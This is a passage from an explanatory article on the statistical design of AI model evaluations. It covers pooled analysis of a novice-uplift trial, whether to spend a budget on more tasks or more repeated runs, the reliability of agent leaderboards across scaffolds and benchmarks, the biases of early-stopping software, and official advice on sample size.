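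One objection to partial pooling is that it assumes the effects are similar across tasks. On task 3, the AI models often gave participants incorrect information, and the AI group did slightly worse. If AI helps with some tasks and hinders others, partial pooling moves the estimate for task 3 towards a benefit that may not exist. Effects may also vary widely between kinds of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) on computer-based tasks, raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Treating those tasks and the laboratory tasks as exchangeable would be a mistake.

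The analysis is also weaker because it was post hoc, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. They say they turned to it because so few people had succeeded. Researchers who have seen a disappointing main result can choose among many reasonable analyses, and a credible interval does not account for that choice. Here, the decision to pool the tasks mattered more than the choice among the four statistical models. The choice of model mattered little because all four gave broadly similar average effects, and cross-validation rewards accurate predictions whether or not AI appears to help.

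Among people who attended nearly every session, the AI group did significantly better on task 2 (p = 0.025), but this was one of several tests, and correcting for the four secondary outcomes would raise the p-value to 0.10. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who fail an early step also miss the later ones.

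*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant. This is fair for the tasks taken together, though the main outcome pointed slightly the other way. The trial did not confirm that AI helped novices complete the core tasks, but the pooled analysis makes a modest benefit more likely than not. Neither analysis rules out a risk ratio of 2.15, the benefit the researchers originally designed the trial to detect.

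## More tasks or more runs: planning a small test

Hong and colleagues planned their trial around success rates that turned out to be too high, and the trial was too small to answer its main question. An evaluator who has already tested an AI model on a few tasks can plan the next test using measured variance components, which describe how much success rates differ between tasks and how much results differ between runs of the same task.

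### Thirty runs, spent in different ways

For AI model A, the estimated variance was 0.223 between tasks and 0.067 between runs of the same task. The table applies these estimates to a budget of 30 runs.

| Design | Standard error for new tasks | Standard error for the tasks in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tasks, 5 runs each | 0.198 | 0.047 |
| 10 tasks, 3 runs each | 0.157 | 0.047 |
| 15 tasks, 2 runs each | 0.131 | 0.047 |
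| 30 tasks, 1 run each | 0.098 | 0.047 |
| 6 tasks, unlimited runs | 0.193 | 0 |

Running 30 tasks once each estimates generalized accuracy twice as precisely as running six tasks five times each. If the goal is to estimate accuracy on just the test's own tasks, only the total number of runs matters.

Repeated runs can reduce the variance of a score by at most a factor of 1/r compared with one run per task, where r is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two runs of the same task. For A, r is 0.77 and this factor is 1.30, so unlimited repeats would make the interval only 12% narrower. Five times as many tasks would make it 55% narrower.

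### How much repetition bought on a programming test

In a study that first appeared in June 2026, Zhou and colleagues measured this limit for 16 AI models on 99 programming problems from LeetCode. They ran the whole test with two prompts, for 15,840 runs in all.

The limit on variance reduction had a median of 1.34, excluding two AI models with inconsistent settings, and ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash. Unlimited repeats would therefore narrow the interval by 14% for the median AI model and by 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. Changing the prompt typically moved the limit by only 0.05. When the intervals allowed for the choice of problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate, and more runs of the same 99 problems would have helped little for many of them.

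These limits apply to one set of problems at a fairly low temperature of 0.3. Runs usually vary more at a higher temperature, or when more of the tasks are of medium difficulty for the model. On the hardest level of GAIA, where the correlation between GPT-4o's runs was only 0.30, unlimited repeats could have narrowed its interval by 45%.

### When a task costs more than a run

The comparison of 30-run designs treats new tasks as free, but somebody has to write and check them. Suppose a task costs c_T to create and each run costs c_R. A test with T tasks and R runs of each then costs T × (c_T + R × c_R). For a fixed budget, the variance of the average is proportional to

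(σ²_B + σ²_W/R) × (c_T + R × c_R)

The first bracket falls as R rises, and the second grows. Their product is smallest at

R = √[(σ²_W / σ²_B) × (c_T / c_R)]

For A, this is 0.55 times the square root of the cost ratio. If a task costs $1,000 to write and a run costs $10, the best number of runs is about five or six. The exact number hardly matters, as a budget of $30,000 shows:

| Runs per task | Tasks the budget allows | Standard error for new tasks |
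|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 28 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 27 | 0.092 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.095 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that repetition is worthwhile when a task costs more than about 3.5 runs. Above that threshold, the formula gives more than one run per task, but the number of runs must be whole. A second run of every task reduces the error only if a task costs more than 2σ²_B/σ²_W runs, which is about seven in their data and in A's.

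The calculation also changes if the same tasks are used to test many AI models. With 20 models, each extra run per task costs $200 in total instead of $10, while the task still costs $1,000 to write. One run per task for each model is then best for estimating the individual scores.

### Other reasons to repeat a task

If the target is a fixed set of tasks, such as the company's 200 regular jobs, only more runs can make the answer more precise. The same is true of measuring how reliably an agent performs one task.

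Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second case in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. Their agents had to find and operate specialist scientific software in four tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. For each task, they ran 432 configurations five times each. The configurations differed in the information given, the use of reasoning, the instructions to check the answer, the time limit and the size of the AI model.

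In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. This share ranged from 18% on an astronomy quiz to 72% on RNA folding. The time limits of 5 to 20 minutes probably contributed, since a small delay could decide whether an agent finished. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each. Adding new tasks would not have shown whether a configuration was dependable on RNA folding.

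Repeats are also more valuable for comparing two AI models on the same tasks than for estimating one score, because pairing cancels most of the variation between tasks but not the luck of the runs. The variance of the difference is

σ²_D / T + (σ²_W,A + σ²_W,B) / (TR)

Here σ²_D measures how much the true gap between the two AI models varies from task to task. The run-to-run variance is 0.067 for A and 0.083 for B. The estimate of σ²_D from the six tasks is zero, which is surely too low.

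Suppose instead that the gap has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across tasks (σ²_D = 0.05). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of ten points at the 5% level, the evaluators would need about 157 tasks with one run per model, or 63 tasks with five runs per model. The second design needs twice as many runs, but it is cheaper if a task costs more than about 1.7 pairs of runs (one by each AI model). An evaluator who considers only the precision of individual scores may therefore plan too few repeat runs per task for the comparison.

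### What a pilot can tell

With one run per task, an evaluator can calculate a valid error bar for new tasks from the spread of the results, but cannot tell how much of that spread is random variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task to estimate the variance components, then spending the rest of the budget mainly on new problems. On their test, repeated runs were useful mainly for estimating these components, because they improved precision only slightly.

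A pilot gives only a rough estimate of the limit on variance reduction. Estimates from two or three runs of half the problems differed from the limit for the other half by an average of 0.18 to 0.27, which is large when the typical limit is only 0.34 above one. Even with five runs of every problem, the average error was 0.16, because the two halves contained different problems. The typical 95% interval for the limit was 0.54 wide with two runs per problem and 0.33 wide with five.

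A pilot with six tasks is much less informative. A's two estimated variance components add up to 0.290, but their true sum cannot exceed 0.25 for pass-or-fail results. The standard error of 0.098 for 30 single runs is therefore slightly too high, as the true value is at most 0.091. The estimate of 0.067 for run-to-run variance, σ²_W, comes from only two of the six tasks, which had mixed results. A Wilson interval for the share of such tasks in the population runs from 10% to 70%. If mixed tasks all have a variance of about 0.2, σ²_W could be between 0.02 and 0.14.

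At $1,000 per task and $10 per run, the best number of runs would then lie between 3 and 11. Choosing five would raise the standard error by at most about 3% above that of the best choice in that range. A poor pilot is therefore good enough for choosing the number of runs. It is less useful for predicting how precise the final comparison of two AI models will be, because that depends on σ²_D, which can hardly be estimated from six tasks.

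### Why more tasks may not settle a ranking

Rankings have sources of error besides tasks and runs. An agent consists of an AI model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026) studied how much a leaderboard's ranking of AI models depends on the scaffolds and benchmarks used. They fitted a Bayesian mixed-effects model to 29,923 pass-or-fail results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering nine benchmarks, 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds. They counted each reasoning-effort level of an AI model as a separate AI model.

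The next table shows where the variance in logits came from. The first column of figures averages many conventional refits, each leaving out one combination of benchmark and scaffold. The second uses the average spreads from the Bayesian fit.

| Source of variation | Conventional refits | Bayesian fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks within a benchmark | 33% | 30% |
| Benchmarks | 26% | 31% |
| Remaining variation, including luck | 24% | 17% |
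| Scaffolds, alone or with particular tasks or benchmarks | 10% | 11% |
| AI models | 3% | 3% |
| AI models with particular benchmarks or scaffolds | 4% | 4% |
| AI models with particular tasks | 0.3% | 4% |

Differences between AI models account for just 3% of the variation, but most of the rest cancels out of a ranking if all the models attempt the same tasks with the same scaffolds. A condition distorts the ranking only when it favours some models over others.

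Hardy and colleagues measure the *reliability* of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the squared correlation between the measured abilities and those that an unlimited range of similar tests would give:

reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + noise)

noise = σ²_MB/b + σ²_MS/s + σ²_MBS/(bs) + σ²_MT/t + σ²_e/(ts)

The letters b, s and t stand for the numbers of benchmarks, scaffolds and tasks. σ²_M is the variance between AI models. The next four variances measure how much an AI model's advantage depends on the benchmark (B), the scaffold (S), both together, or the task (T), and σ²_e is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks only the last two terms. The Bayesian estimates give roughly these results:

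| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 50 tasks from one benchmark, one scaffold | 0.44 |
| 450 tasks from one benchmark, one scaffold | 0.46 |
| 50 tasks from nine benchmarks, one scaffold | 0.69 |
| 450 tasks from nine benchmarks, one scaffold | 0.75 |
| 450 tasks from nine benchmarks, two scaffolds | 0.84 |

Fifty tasks spread over nine benchmarks are better here than any number of tasks from one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks across benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with over $47,000 for the whole set.

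The conclusion depends on what the evaluator wants to rank. Within single benchmarks, rankings of complete agents (fixed pairings of an AI model and a scaffold) had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the AI models themselves had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84, and unlimited tasks would have added at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

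These figures are less certain than they look. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared in just one benchmark, so the spread between scaffolds is hard to estimate. In the joint fit, the 95% interval for σ_MS runs from 0.05 to 0.61 logits, so scaffolds could hardly affect the ranking, or their effect could be nearly as large as the differences between AI models. In the table above, the conventional and Bayesian estimates of how much an AI model's advantage depends on the task also differ by a factor of more than ten.

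The statistical model's ability estimates predicted rankings on four outside benchmarks better than average scores did, with a mean rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.79 compared with 0.46. But each comparison involved only 6 to 20 AI models, and the interval for the improvement included zero in all four. Only nine of the 54 AI models had been tested on every benchmark, so the averages also reflected the difficulty of the benchmarks each model was tested on.

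### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Instead of fixing the number of runs in advance, an evaluator can decide during the test. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a free software package from the UK AI Security Institute, called optstop, which does this at two levels:

1. For each task, it calculates a credible interval for the success rate after every run. When the interval is narrower than a chosen width, the package stops repeating that task.
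2. For each group of tasks, such as one AI model on one benchmark, it fits a hierarchical Bayesian model at regular intervals. When the credible interval for the group's average success rate is narrow enough, it ends the test of that group.

If an interval has almost stopped shrinking, the package can also stop before reaching the chosen width. By default it uses 97% intervals.

With a required width of five percentage points, the task-level rule applies to a task that succeeds every time only after about 58 runs. In a test with at most ten runs per task, any savings at this precision must therefore come from the group-level rule.

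Pilditch tested the package in nine settings with about 200 tasks and ten planned runs of each. He completed all the planned runs so he could compare the full results with those up to the point where the package would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs. The savings were 59% to 84% for pass-or-fail scores and larger for continuous scores, which give more information per run.

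However, ten runs of every task is an excessive baseline. Running each of 200 tasks once would take 90% fewer runs. In the pass-or-fail setting with the largest saving, the package stopped after 318 runs, about 1.6 per task. Planning two runs per task would have saved 80%.

### What early stopping can get wrong

A string of failures can end a test before a rare success appears. If an AI model succeeds in 0.65% of runs, independently of the task, 120 runs have a 46% chance of containing no successes. The package therefore multiplies the interval's width by five when estimated performance is very low, which delays stopping.

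In a simulation with that success rate, the package without this safeguard stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. But the simulation applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%. The default threshold is 1%, so the 2.7% estimate would probably not have triggered the safeguard.

Pilditch describes the group-level interval as an interval for the population's average success rate, but the package computes it for the average over the tasks tested so far. On GPQA Diamond, the package stopped GPT-4o's test after 815 runs, about four per question, because the interval was less than five points wide. If runs were as strongly correlated as in the programming study, a 97% interval for new questions of the same kind would be about 14 points wide.

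This probably explains why nominal 94% intervals in another of Pilditch's simulations contained the true population rate only about 80% of the time. He attributes the shortfall to small samples and to estimating the population rate indirectly. In that simulation, the choice of tasks and chance variation between runs contributed equally to the variance of the average, but the interval accounted only for the variation between runs. It was therefore too narrow by a factor of √2, which gives 82% coverage. Running the same tasks more times would lower the coverage further.

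Early stopping biases some estimates, including the observed success rate. Suppose an AI model's true success rate on a task is 20%, and the evaluators stop after five runs if all of them fail and otherwise continue to ten. They stop early 33% of the time and record a success rate of 0%. Over many such tests, the observed success rate averages 16.7% instead of 20%.

The *stopping rule principle* in Bayesian inference is a partial answer. With a fixed prior, the posterior depends on the data and not on why the evaluators stopped, so they do not need to correct it for the stopping rule. The posterior mean can still be biased for some success rates. The principle also does not strictly cover the package's task-level rule, because that rule uses a prior that depends on the results so far, although the prior's influence fades quickly.

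The measured bias was small. Averaged over the nine settings, the full and shortened tests differed by 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to 0.003. Some settings had larger differences, such as −0.011 in one pass-or-fail setting and 0.006 in another, which partly cancel in the average. In three of the nine settings, the estimates were too uncertain to establish equivalence within the chosen margin. The comparison also used only tasks that both versions included, so it could not detect bias from tasks the shortened test never reached.

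Skipped tasks matter most if the easiest ones come first, because the package may then stop before it reaches the hard ones. When Pilditch shuffled the tasks 15 times, the choice of early tasks shifted pass-or-fail estimates by at most 0.012. The evaluation software can shuffle tasks, but evaluators have to switch that option on.

### Official advice on sample size

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. It recommends a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of tasks. It also recommends several runs of each task, within the budget, and a small trial first to limit costs. It gives no minimum number of tasks or runs. Tests of agents are outside its scope, although it notes that many of the practices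 apply to them too.

A simple version of such a calculation for A assumes the largest possible variance, 0.25. To estimate generalized accuracy to within ten points, the evaluators need (1.96/0.10)² × 0.25, or about 96 tasks with one run each. With an intraclass correlation of 0.77, even unlimited runs per task would only reduce this to 74 tasks.

Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from an AI model, but they should not do this on the tasks that produce the final score. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final evaluation, though it says that absolute numbers matter more. In a test with 30 tasks, this split would leave only six to nine for the final score, and the standard error could be as high as 20 percentage points with six tasks or 17 with nine. Evaluators with so few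 tasks would do better to adjust their prompts on similar tasks from an older test.
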